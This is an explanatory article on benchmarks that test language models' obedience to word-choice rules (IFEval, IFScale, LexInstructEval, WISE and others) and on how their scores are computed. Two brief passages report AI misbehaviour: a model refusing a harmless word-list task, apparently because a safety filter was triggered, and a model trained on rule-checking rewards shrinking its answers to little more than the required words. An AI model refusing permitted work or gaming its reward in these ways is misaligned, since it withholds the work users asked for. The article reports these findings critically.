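# Testing whether language models obey rules about word choice and vocabulary level

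## What a rule about words is, and what it takes to test one

A lexical constraint is a rule about which words a text must, may or must not contain, or how the writer may use a word. Style guides, school readers and aircraft maintenance manuals have used such rules for decades. People now give the same rules to language models, the programs that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use to write replies to a typed request (the prompt). To test how well the models obey, researchers build benchmarks, which are sets of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the replies.

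Suppose someone types, "Write a friendly safety notice about ladders for beginners, as a bulleted list of under 100 words, and do not use the word 'hazard'." Only the last clause is a lexical constraint. "About ladders" sets the topic, "friendly" the tone and "bulleted list" the format. "Under 100 words" is a length rule, and any 99 words would satisfy it. "For beginners" is harder to classify because it describes a reader, and nobody can check a text against it without first deciding which words a beginner knows. If the person attaches a list of 1,000 permitted words, it becomes a lexical constraint.

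Researchers define lexical rules differently. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for keywords that a text must include. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) separates lexical rules from rules about format (including length), semantics (topic, style and sentiment) and "utility" (helpfulness and factual accuracy). *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a wider "lexical" group in its benchmark, MOSAIC, which includes positive language and a readability target.

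Readability really belongs elsewhere. A readability formula estimates how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and the number of its syllables. The Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948 and which MOSAIC uses, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and a higher score means an easier text. No word list enters into it. Swap "hazard" for "danger" in the ladder notice and the score does not move, because both words have two syllables, yet one version breaks the rule and the other obeys it.

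A readability target can also make a word rule harder to follow. For nearly all the models in their experiments, Purpura and colleagues found a negative correlation between reaching a Flesch score of 70 to 80 and including the required keywords (−0.32 for Mixtral-8x7B). This is unsurprising, because replacing a one-syllable word with a five-syllable keyword in a 100-word notice lowers the score by about 3.4 points, so three such keywords can move it across the whole ten-point band. Success at one kind of rule also doesn't predict success at the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept forbidden keywords out of 99.6% of its responses but hit the readability band in 60.2%, a difference that a single average for a "lexical" group containing both rules would hide.

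### Kinds of rule

Most lexical constraints that people give to models fall under one of seven heads. The examples all suit the ladder notice.

| Kind of rule | Example | What has to be true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Required word | Include "gloves". | The word occurs at least once. |
| Forbidden word | Do not use "hazard". | The word occurs nowhere. |
| Exact count | Use "warning" exactly twice. | The word occurs two times, no more and no fewer. |
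| Position | Begin the second paragraph with "Never". | That word stands in that place. |
| Replacement | Write "start" instead of "commence". | "Commence" is gone and "start" does its work. |
| Restricted use | Use "test" only as a noun, and "follow" only to mean "come after". | Every occurrence has the permitted part of speech or meaning. |
| Closed vocabulary | Use only words on the attached list. | Every word in the text is on the list. |

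*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that includes all of the first four kinds. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a program can verify. Counting rules have since become more elaborate. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which includes a prompt, displayed by the Stanford AIMS Lab, that requires "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times and "labyrinth" five times in one reply. Few people need a rule like that, but editors often forbid words. The team behind GOV.UK, the British government's website, keeps a list of buzzwords and jargon that its writers should not use, and built a tool that highlights them as an editor types (*Avoiding 'words to avoid'*, 2014).

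The replacement, restricted use and closed vocabulary rules come mainly from graded word lists for learners and from controlled languages, which are versions of a natural language limited by approved words and writing rules. SpeciaLex, a 2024 benchmark, draws on expert lists of this sort. A closed vocabulary is the most demanding rule in the table because it bans every word not on the list, so a single unlisted word in a long text breaks it.

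### What counts as the word

A rule is testable if someone can tell whether any given text obeys it. Zhou and colleagues write this as a function that takes a response and an instruction and returns true or false. Compliance is the value of that function, so a text can comply even if it is badly written or incorrect.

Ordinary instructions often fail to define such a function. For example, "do not use 'find'" doesn't specify whether "found" and "finding" are also banned. Until somebody decides, "The crew found the leak" neither obeys nor breaks the rule.

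Linguists have terms for making the decision. A token is one occurrence of a word in a text, a type is a distinct word form, and a lemma is the dictionary form that groups inflections, so "find", "finds" and "found" share the lemma "find". These two sentences come from a repair manual: "Find the valve. If the crew found the valve open, close the valve." They contain 13 tokens but only 8 types, because "the" occurs four times and "valve" three times. They contain 7 lemmas, because "find" and "found" share one. Eight of the tokens are content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs). The other five, "if" and the four uses of "the", are function words, which have a mostly grammatical role. If capitals are ignored, the text breaks a ban on the form "find" once and a ban on the lemma twice. Changing the opening to "Locate the valve" would satisfy the first ban but not the second, because "found"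 remains.

How a program looks for the word settles the matter in practice. *Casting a Wide Net* (2019), a work on locating idioms in text, sets out several methods of matching that carry over directly:

- Exact matching with word boundaries catches "find" and nothing else.
- Fuzzy matching, which allows up to three extra letters at the end of a word, catches "finds" and "finding" but also "finder", and it misses "found".
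- Inflectional matching first generates all the forms of the word and then searches for each, so it catches "find", "finds", "finding" and "found".

Even the inflectional method wrongly matches "found" in "They want to found a company", where it is a different verb from "find" and has its own lemma. It also matches "finding" in "the main finding of the report", a noun that many dictionaries list separately. To tell these cases apart from forms of "find", a program has to work out the role of each word in its sentence.

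Most benchmark builders count only the exact form of a word. In the test cases that Google Research published with the code of IFEval, a passage about generative transformers passes even though "gene" and "transform" are forbidden. Capitalization doesn't matter in those tests, so a ban on "POWER" also covers "power". Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked models to include up to 500 given words in a business report and counted "accountable" as a failure when the prompt had "accountability". When Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, "customers" did not count for "customer" either. Both prompts did tell the model to include the exact word.

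Exact matching makes a ban easier to satisfy and a requirement harder. A text containing "hazards" passes a ban on "hazard", while a text containing only "customers" fails a requirement to use "customer". Somebody who bans "hazard" from a notice for beginners would presumably object to the plural as well.

Attempts to put near misses in their own category have a similar problem. Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish words that a report omits from words that it contains in a modified form. A modified form must share at least the first 80% of the required word's letters. "Strategic" qualifies as a modified form of "strategy" because it shares the first seven of eight letters. But "accountable", their own example of a modified form, shares only the first nine of the fourteen letters in "accountability", so under their threshold "accountability" would count as omitted.

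### From prompt to score

A benchmark for lexical constraints needs a prompt, a rule, a checker and a score. In MOSAIC, Purpura and colleagues build each prompt from a writing task such as a marketing email, a product such as wireless earbuds, and one to twenty rules from a pool of 21. The checker determines whether the reply complies with the rules. MOSAIC uses a program to check rules about words, format and syntax, and a language model, called a judge model, to check matters such as tone. Two human annotators agreed with the judge model at rates of 0.82 and 0.83.

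Judge models are a poor choice for rules about words. Wen and colleagues found them very poor at checking keyword inclusion and text length, and used programs for those checks instead. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge model with a program on prompts with five instructions each, only some of them about words. The program found that 57.4% of the replies obeyed all five. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the judge, the figure was 81.5%. A newer judge may do better, but using one seems unnecessary when a string search can answer the question.

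Programs have cut-offs too. In the test cases from Google Research, a text that should include "romantic", "river" and "Mona Lisa" fails if "Mona Lisa" is missing. MOSAIC's programs return a degree of compliance between 0 and 1, and 0.5 or more counts as a pass, so a reply with two of three keywords would presumably pass. Zhou and colleagues report a strict score and a looser one, under which a reply passes if any of several edited versions of it passes. The looser score is meant to excuse stray formatting and chatty openings, but one of the edits deletes the first line, so a reply can pass if a forbidden word occurs only in that line.

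An empty reply satisfies every forbidden-word rule and every closed vocabulary because it contains no words. Benchmark builders therefore add conditions on the reply as a whole. Jaroslawicz and colleagues repeat the request when a reply refuses the task in fewer than 20 words or when a judge model finds the report incoherent. The evaluation in *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, gives zero to any reply that is incoherent or in the wrong language, however many of the stated rules it satisfies. These conditions are sensible, but they mean that the score no longer measures only compliance with the stated rules.

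The last step is to turn the results into a score, and two different scores are called accuracy. Per-rule accuracy is the number of rules satisfied divided by the number of rules given. Per-prompt accuracy is the number of prompts with every rule satisfied divided by the number of prompts, so one broken rule makes the whole prompt count as failed.

Per-rule and per-prompt accuracy can differ widely. If a model is given ten prompts with four rules each and breaks ten of the forty rules, its per-rule accuracy is 75%. Its per-prompt accuracy is zero if it breaks one rule in every prompt, but 70% if all ten failures fall within three prompts.

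The gap between per-rule and per-prompt scores is modest when prompts contain few rules. On IFEval, where prompts average about one and a half rules, GPT-4 scored 83.6% per rule and 76.9% per prompt in 2023. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested fifteen models on prompts with up to twelve rules, using 36 types of rule that include mandatory and forbidden words. The models followed each of those two word rules 98% of the time when it was the only rule in the prompt. When prompts had eight rules of mixed types, the models followed about 41% of the individual rules and satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of prompts.

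Vasileva attributes the collapse to failures being nearly independent. Breaking one rule makes breaking another only slightly more likely, so the chances of success roughly multiply. This holds for a given model and set of rules, but not for the averages. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but the measured rate is 5.7%, most likely because the average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard rules.

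Models can rank differently depending on whether a table reports scores per prompt or per rule. Harada and colleagues found the same ranking either way, but Vasileva found different ones. In Vasileva's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro came third of fifteen models per prompt, with 39.4%, and eleventh per rule, with 42.1%. Llama 3.1 405B satisfied more of the individual rules (46.4%) but completed far fewer prompts (12.4%). Part of this difference may come from pooling, since a twelve-rule prompt adds twelve entries to the per-rule figure and only one to the per-prompt figure.

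Per-rule accuracy also depends on what the builders count as one rule. IFEval treats a list of three required keywords as one rule, while Jaroslawicz and colleagues would treat it as three. If the keywords are "romantic", "river" and "Mona Lisa", a reply that omits only "Mona Lisa" scores 0% under IFEval's count and 67% under the other. It fails the prompt under both.

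## Required, counted and placed words: rules that a program can check

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval in 2023 from instructions that a program can verify. They distrusted the two usual ways to grade replies, because human graders were slow and inconsistent and a judge model could be wrong without anyone noticing. Besides required, forbidden, counted and placed words, IFEval's rules mainly cover length, format, letter case and punctuation.

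Each prompt began as a writing task with one to three rules added. A language model removed illogical combinations and reworded the rest, and the researchers then edited the results by hand. The rewording was needed because if a rule had been phrased the same way in every prompt, nobody could have told whether a model could follow the rule in general or only in that phrasing.

IFEval's strict score checks each reply unchanged. Its loose score also checks edited versions, made by removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic type, deleting the first line, deleting the last line, or any combination of these. That gives eight versions, including the original, and the reply passes if any of them follows the rule. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model writes that sentence in bold. The asterisks prevent an exact match, so the email fails the strict check but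 passes the loose one. Loose scoring raised GPT-4's per-prompt accuracy from 76.9% to 79.3%. Only about a tenth of the failed prompts passed under it, so stray formatting was evidently not the main problem.

IFEval's rules give little control over where a word appears, though. "Include 'gloves'" allows the word anywhere in the reply, and only the rule about the first word of a paragraph specifies a word's position inside the text. IFEval has no way to require that the last sentence of the second paragraph begin with "Wear".

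### A grammar for word rules

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LexInstructEval*, describe a benchmark that can express such rules. They write every rule as a triplet of procedure, relation and value. The procedure says where to look, the relation says how to compare, and the value is what to compare with. A procedure is a path of one or more steps, and each step names a level of text (paragraph, line, bullet, sentence, word, letter and so on) and an operation:

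| Symbol | What the operation does | Relations it can go with |
|---|---|---|
| @N | Picks the Nth element; @−1 picks the last and @ alone picks all | Starts with, ends with, contains, the negatives of these three, and equals |
| !N | Takes everything before the Nth element | Contains, does not contain |
| $N | Takes everything after the Nth element | Contains, does not contain, equals |
| % | Takes what lies between the elements | Equals |
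| # | Counts | Numerical comparisons such as =, < and > |

The rule about "Wear" then becomes

⟨paragraph @2 → sentence @−1, starts with, "Wear"⟩.

Here is a reply to test it on:

> Check the ladder before each use. Look for cracks.
>
> Never stand on the top rung. Wear gloves and boots.

The checker works in three stages. It first isolates the relevant text by splitting the reply at the blank line, keeping the second paragraph, splitting that into sentences and keeping the last one, "Wear gloves and boots." It then selects what to compare, which is the sentence itself because this rule has no counting step. Finally, it applies the relation, finds that the sentence starts with "Wear", and returns true.

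In a counting rule such as ⟨paragraph @2 → word #, =, 10⟩, the second stage counts the words in the paragraph. There are ten, so this rule holds too. The rule ⟨paragraph @, contains, "ladder"⟩ fails because @ alone means every paragraph, and the second one does not contain the word.

Suppose the model had opened with "Here is your safety notice:" on its own line, followed by a blank line. That line would become the first paragraph, and the advice about checking the ladder would become the second, which ends with "Look for cracks." The reply would fail the strict check although the notice hadn't changed. Ren and colleagues also report a loose score, modelled on IFEval's, which removes conversational filler before checking. The difference between the two scores was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.2 percentage points.

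The right-hand column of the table is part of what Ren and colleagues call conflict filtering. It prevents nonsense such as a sentence that is "greater than 5" and leaves only one way to write each rule. For example, "the text before sentence 5 starts with X" means the same as "sentence 1 starts with X", so the grammar allows only the second form. But the filters apply to each triplet separately, so a prompt could still require exactly three sentences and also a fifth sentence that begins with "Wear". To catch such contradictions, the team screened the prompts with a language model and then had expert annotators review them.

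A program also grades each prompt as easy, medium or hard. It gives points for the depth of the path, demanding operations (% earns more points than @N), strict relations ("equals" earns more than "contains") and complicated values. It then multiplies the total by a factor that grows with the number of rules.

The finished benchmark has 2,475 prompts (1,243 in English and 1,232 in Chinese), of which 1,078 are hard. Templates turn the triplets into sentences such as "The response must contain exactly 5 sentences." This rule is about length, so the benchmark covers more than the word rules that "Lex" in its name suggests.

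On a sample of 500 cases, the checker agreed with human experts 97% of the time. Vasileva tested a different set of programs with 444 prompts whose rules provably cannot all be followed at once. The programs failed every reply from fifteen models. This method is clever and takes little effort, but it can only expose a checker that is too lenient, because one that wrongly fails good replies would also pass the test.

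### What the models of 2025 scored

Ren and colleagues tested 31 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and averaged the results of four runs. Strict accuracy ranged from 18.8% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, to 70.2% for OpenAI's o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.9%, Claude Opus 4 37.0% and GPT-4o 27.8%. On the hard prompts, o3 scored 49.8%, while Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below 20%.

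The paper says that models trained for reasoning consistently beat those that were not, but its own results don't quite support this. The R1-Distill Qwen reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all scored slightly below the ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Four models from a single family, OpenAI's o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored above 64%, and no other model passed 51%.

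Ren and colleagues wrote the Chinese and English prompts independently, so the English prompts may be harder. That could explain why most models did better in Chinese (o3 scored 76.9% in Chinese and 63.5% in English), although Ren and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the language.

Their main finding is that an extra level of nesting usually lowered accuracy more than an extra shallow rule did. It comes from splitting the scores for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 by the depth of the path and by the number of rules. This covers only two models, and a level of depth is hardly comparable to a rule. Still, the finding fits other evidence that placed words are hard for models. Harada and colleagues built their benchmark, ManyIFEval, from IFEval's rules but left out the rule about the first word of a given paragraph because models so rarely obeyed it.

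### When rules accumulate

ManyIFEval keeps 15 of IFEval's rule types and 216 of its writing tasks. Each task comes in ten versions, with one to ten compatible rules, so that only the number of rules changes.

Models follow individual rules fairly reliably, but small failure rates compound. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it follows all ten in about 60% of replies (0.95¹⁰). At 98% per rule, it follows all ten in about 82%.

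The measured pass rate fell from 57.4% with five rules to 21.3% with ten. If the rules were independent, a model that followed each one about 86% of the time would follow all ten about 21% of the time. The decline was regular enough for Harada and colleagues to predict the ten-rule pass rate from results for up to nine rules. Their only predictor was the number of rules, and the average error was three percentage points.

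IFScale, the business-report test that Jaroslawicz and colleagues published in July 2025, goes much further, with lists of 10 to 500 required words. They tested 20 models from seven providers, and at 500 words even the best included only 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect until the list reached a certain length, and then their accuracy fell. As lists grew, accuracy fell steadily for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and exponentially for GPT-4o. Models were more likely to include words that came early in the list, and this effect was strongest with lists of 150 to 200 words.

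Less than a year later, in May 2026, Arize repeated the test. The newer models included all 500 words, so the company lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the words at 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. Some failures had causes other than losing track of words. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and printed little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused the task, apparently because some combinations of words in the list set off a safety filter.

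Arize takes these results as evidence, though not proof, that a prompt can now carry about 2,000 instructions of other kinds as well. This seems too generous, because rules that require a word are unusually easy to follow. A model can work through the list, putting each word wherever it fits, and nothing it writes later can undo that. A rule that forbids a word is harder to follow because the model could break it in any sentence.

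Models did much worse on a test with mixed rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were in every prompt: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of replies with ten rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. No model obeyed all 80 rules in more than 2% of replies.

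These are per-prompt scores, so they would fall as rules were added even if each rule stayed equally easy to follow. But the fall is too large for that to be the only cause. Suppose that all of Claude Sonnet 5's failures at ten rules came from the five rules about particular words, and that such rules stayed equally hard and failed independently. About 64% of the replies with 40 rules would then have been perfect (0.938⁷, since 35 word rules are seven times five). The real figure was 24%, so the individual rules must have become harder to follow as the list grew. The length limit probably contributed, because each required word takes up room in a short essay. The business reports in IFScale could be any length.

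Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured obedience to replacement rules more finely by giving GPT-4o mini lists of words to replace with other words in a meaningless text. Because the text is meaningless, no replacement can affect another, and each occurrence has exactly one right answer that a program can compute. Across 2,958 requests and 642,430 occurrences, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. At the highest density of words to replace, it could follow only 18 or 19.

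GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the method is more interesting than the number. But the method leaves out much of what makes replacing words difficult in practice. In a real manual, "start" has to fit the grammar and meaning of a sentence written around "commence".

### Rules for one section and rules for the whole text

Rules also differ in how much text they cover. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) presents LIFT-Bench, a benchmark in which a model drafts a document on a given topic. Most of the 784 tasks include an outline, and each of their rules applies to only one section. For example, one task requires the word "tournament" at least three times in the section on history. The other tasks, called flat, have no outline, so their rules apply to the whole document. Programs check the rules about words, language, letter case and emoji, while a judge model checks content,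 tables and lists. The score is a weighted share of the rules satisfied.

One would expect the tasks with outlines to be harder, since they have up to 80 rules and the flat ones have at most ten. For the strongest models it was the other way round:

| Model | Rules for single sections | Rules for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 66% |
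| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 71% |

The number of rules does not explain the difference. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten or fewer rules, all but one model still did significantly worse on the flat ones.

The actual cause is less clear. The program that generates the tasks doesn't check whether the rules conflict, and in a flat task they all apply to the same text, so some flat tasks may be impossible to satisfy fully. That can't be the full explanation, because Kimi K3 scored 84% on the same tasks. The scores in the table also reflect more than word rules, since much of each score depends on the judge model, which accepted 45 of 78 passages that human annotators had marked as failing.

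For a second LIFT-Bench result, which is easier to interpret, Goldstein and colleagues held the number of rules in a section fixed and added rules to other sections. Each step up in density lowered the section's score by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3, but by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Strong models can therefore largely keep the rules for one section apart from the rules for another. If a word matters only in a manual's warnings, the rule should probably cover just the warnings, not the whole manual.

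Goldstein and colleagues also tested such checkers as the reward in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a published training set that rewards replies for satisfying rules that a program can check, whether or not they answer the request. The model's score rose from 27.0% to 43.0% on IFBench and from 71.2% to 76.4% on IFEval. But the median length of its answers on held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with further training. Some replies contained little more than the required words. Answers did not shrink in this way when the reward also covered content.

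### The same rule in other words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested how much the wording of a rule affects scores. Their evaluation suite, WISE, changes only the wording and keeps the task, the rule and the checker the same. One rule required a given keyword to occur exactly once. For each of 100 tasks, they stated this rule positively, as a direct prohibition, and as an instruction to avoid anything else, and collected three replies per task.

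| Model | Positive | Prohibition | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.7% | 79.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 73.7% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| Mistral Small | 62.3% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| Average of the six | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |

The wording changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-4.1 mini comes first with the positive wording and fourth with "avoid", so a benchmark builder who used only one wording would have reported a different winner depending on which one they chose.

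Most of the extra failures were omissions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash included as a seventh model, the share of replies that left out the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid", while repeated use of the keyword became rarer. The models seem to have treated an instruction about how often to use the word as a ban on it.

Positive wording can also lower compliance. Zhan and colleagues tested a length rule on nine models. Compliance was 54.9% with "Answer using exactly N words", but 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which is also positive, and 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Claude Opus 4.8's compliance was 83.0% with the "avoid" version and 80.7% with the simple positive one, but 35.7% with the positive sentence that ended with the number. In a test of whether replies followed a strict data format,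 "avoid" had the best average of the three wordings.

The odd wordings of the length rule seem mostly clear to people. Five annotators judged the rule's wordings, and for every wording at least 90% of their judgments were that it required exactly N words. They were unanimous about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet this wording lowered compliance by 12.2 points in an eleven-model comparison. The annotators did not judge the keyword wordings, so those could still be unclear to people.

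The layout and position of a list of rules can also matter. Eliav presented the same rules as a formatted list, plain text, prose or a table, and no format was reliably best. When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, to the user's message, the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed rose by 6.6 percentage points, while the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed fell by 8.7.

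So a score based on one wording measures the model and that wording together. This matters most for benchmarks with fixed templates, such as LexInstructEval and IFScale. IFEval's varied phrasings partly reduce the problem, but a single average over them doesn't show how much the phrasing mattered. Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the average over several wordings, the worst result, and the gap between best and worst. For the keyword rule, these are 59.0%, 44.3% and 33.2 points. The worst result depends on which wordings the testers try, so it isn't a true lower limit. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to ignore a lead of two or three points on a benchmark that uses only one template.

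Newer and larger models, few of which were included in the keyword test, may be less sensitive but are unlikely to be immune. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues in which a model got credit for an IFEval task only if it also solved several close variants, some of them paraphrases. Even the score of GPT-5, the most robust model in that study, dropped by 18.3%.

### Scores of the 2026 models

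IFBench uses different types of checkable rules from IFEval, so that training a model on IFEval's rules raises its score less. Ai2, the research institute that released IFBench, lists GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and GPT-5.4 at 73.9%, with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 between 54.3% and 58.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks near the top of the general index of model ability that Ai2 cites alongside these scores, so a model can be weak on checkable rules without being weak overall.

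The hardest test is *ComplexIF* (November 2026), which spreads rules over conversations of several turns. Its checkable rules include placing a keyword at an exact word position and keeping the length within a range. On average, models satisfied 37.5% of the individual checkable rules, compared with 90.6% of ordinary requirements such as keeping to a persona or staying within a scope. Only two models, both versions of Gemini, satisfied more than half of the checkable rules.

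| Test | What the percentage counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| IFScale, extended by Arize | Required words included, from a list of 5,000 | GPT-5.5 99%, Claude Opus 4.7 about 50% |
| IFBench, from Ai2 | Success on less familiar checkable rules | GPT-5.5 75.9%, three Claude models 54.3–58.6% |
| LIFT-Bench, flat tasks, from Goldstein and colleagues | Rules of all kinds satisfied | Kimi K3 84%, GPT-5.6 Sol 66%, Claude Fable 5 65% |
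| Forty rules in a short essay, from Eliav | Replies that obey every rule | Gemini 3.5 Flash 31.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 23.8% |
| *ComplexIF* | Individual checkable rules satisfied | 37.5% on average |

GPT-5.5 has scores of 99% and 75.9% in the table, and the difference comes largely from the kind of rule. The best models now almost always manage to include a required word somewhere in a long report, but placing a word at an exact position is much harder. To make "gloves" the fortieth word of a notice, a model has to write exactly 39 words before it.

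## Forbidden words: how hard the rule is depends on how likely the word was

A model that writes a safety notice without the word "hazard" has obeyed a ban on "hazard". But if it would have left the word out anyway, the pass is only weak evidence that it follows instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, scored 99.6% on forbidden keywords in MOSAIC, but that score doesn't measure how many of its responses the ban changed.

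To find out, a tester needs the unconstrained baseline rate, which is the share of replies that contain the word when the same model gets the same prompt without the rule. Suppose a tester collects 100 ladder notices without any ban and 100 under each of two bans:

| Forbidden word | Notices with the word, no ban | Notices with the word, ban | Pass rate | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hazard" | 60 | 5 | 95% | 92% |
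| "scaffold" | 6 | 5 | 95% | 17% |

The last column is the drop divided by the baseline, so (60 − 5) / 60 = 92% for "hazard". The pass rates are equal, but a model that ignored the bans would score 40% on the first test and 94% on the second. The drop from six to five on the second test could also be chance, so a rare word makes a poor test even when the tester measures the baseline.

Outside benchmarks, people often ban a word because a model overuses it. In April 2026 the standing instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, forbade talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training that rewarded metaphors with creatures in them, mainly for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses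 but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A ban on "goblin" would therefore have been a far harder test with the personality switched on, which is why a baseline measured for one prompt can't simply be reused for another.

An older experiment shows how misleading a pass rate can be without a baseline. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) told models to avoid a topic in conversations that tended to lead to it. The ban covered whole topics, not single words, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Without the instruction, every model mentioned the topic in about 33% of replies. With it, the rate was 13% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 36% for OpenHermes-7B. OpenHermes-7B therefore had a 64% pass rate, even though it mentioned the topic slightly more often with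 the instruction than without it.

### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how violations rise with the forbidden word's baseline probability. The 2,500 prompts ask for one-word answers, for example the capital of France without the word "Paris". They are divided equally among idioms, facts, common sense, creative prompts and surreal ones. Rana accepted a prompt only if a judge model that hadn't seen the intended word gave that word as its best answer.

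Rana measures the baseline with semantic pressure, written P₀, which is the probability that the model's answer begins with the forbidden word when the prompt contains no ban. It sums the probabilities of the word's different capitalizations and counts only the whole word, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" doesn't. For one-word answers, P₀ is practically the unconstrained baseline rate, calculated from the model's probabilities instead of counted in a sample of replies.

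Rana then added the ban and collected 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, summarizes the trend:

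violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

At a pressure of 0.5, the exponent is 2.95 − 1.38 = 1.57. Since e^1.57 is about 4.8, the predicted violation rate is 1/(1 + 4.8), or 17%. The measured rate around that pressure was 21%, so the fit is rough, and results for individual prompts vary widely. The formula is useful for estimating how often a class of bans will fail, but not for predicting whether a particular ban will.

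The ban lowered the word's probability most on the prompts where it failed most often. Rana divides the prompts by whether the model's most likely answer broke the rule. At pressures of 0.8 and above, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on the 465 prompts that passed and by 0.19 on the 438 that failed, an average drop of about 0.56. At pressures below 0.2, it lowered the probability by 0.02 on the 942 prompts that passed and raised it by 0.41 on the 62 that failed, so the average barely changed.

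On low-pressure prompts, Qwen2.5 avoided the forbidden word in about 95% of its answers, even though the ban had not, on average, made the word any less likely. On high-pressure prompts, it avoided the word in only 56% of answers, but the ban had cut the word's probability by more than half. Anyone who compared only the pass rates would wrongly conclude that the ban had more effect on the low-pressure prompts.

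### What happens inside the model

The same pressure can lead to different outcomes, and Rana looked inside the model for the difference. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each one updates an internal state, which the last layer uses to produce the next piece of text. A technique called the logit lens estimates what the model would write if it stopped at a given layer.

The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until about layer 22. Without the ban, it rose to 0.93 or 0.94 on high-pressure prompts, whether or not the model obeyed the ban when given it. With the ban, the probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 on the prompts that passed, but kept rising to 0.86 on the prompts that failed. The ban therefore had less effect in the last few layers on the prompts that failed, and a stronger initial preference for the word can't explain the failures. Some of the gap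 between 0.22 and 0.86 follows from the definition of failure, because a prompt fails only if the model outputs the word, which requires a high final probability.

To test for cause and effect, Rana ran the prompt with the ban but swapped in the internal state from the run without it, one layer at a time. Swaps in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. On prompts that had passed, the swap at layer 27 raised the banned word's probability by 0.38, which confirms that the late state carried the effect of the ban. On prompts that had failed, late swaps lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so in those cases the ban had been pushing the model towards the word.

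### Does naming a word make it more likely?

Rana found that only a minority of failures fit the popular theory that banning a word makes a language model more likely to use it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, and also in 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to keep the word out. In the remaining third, it made little difference.

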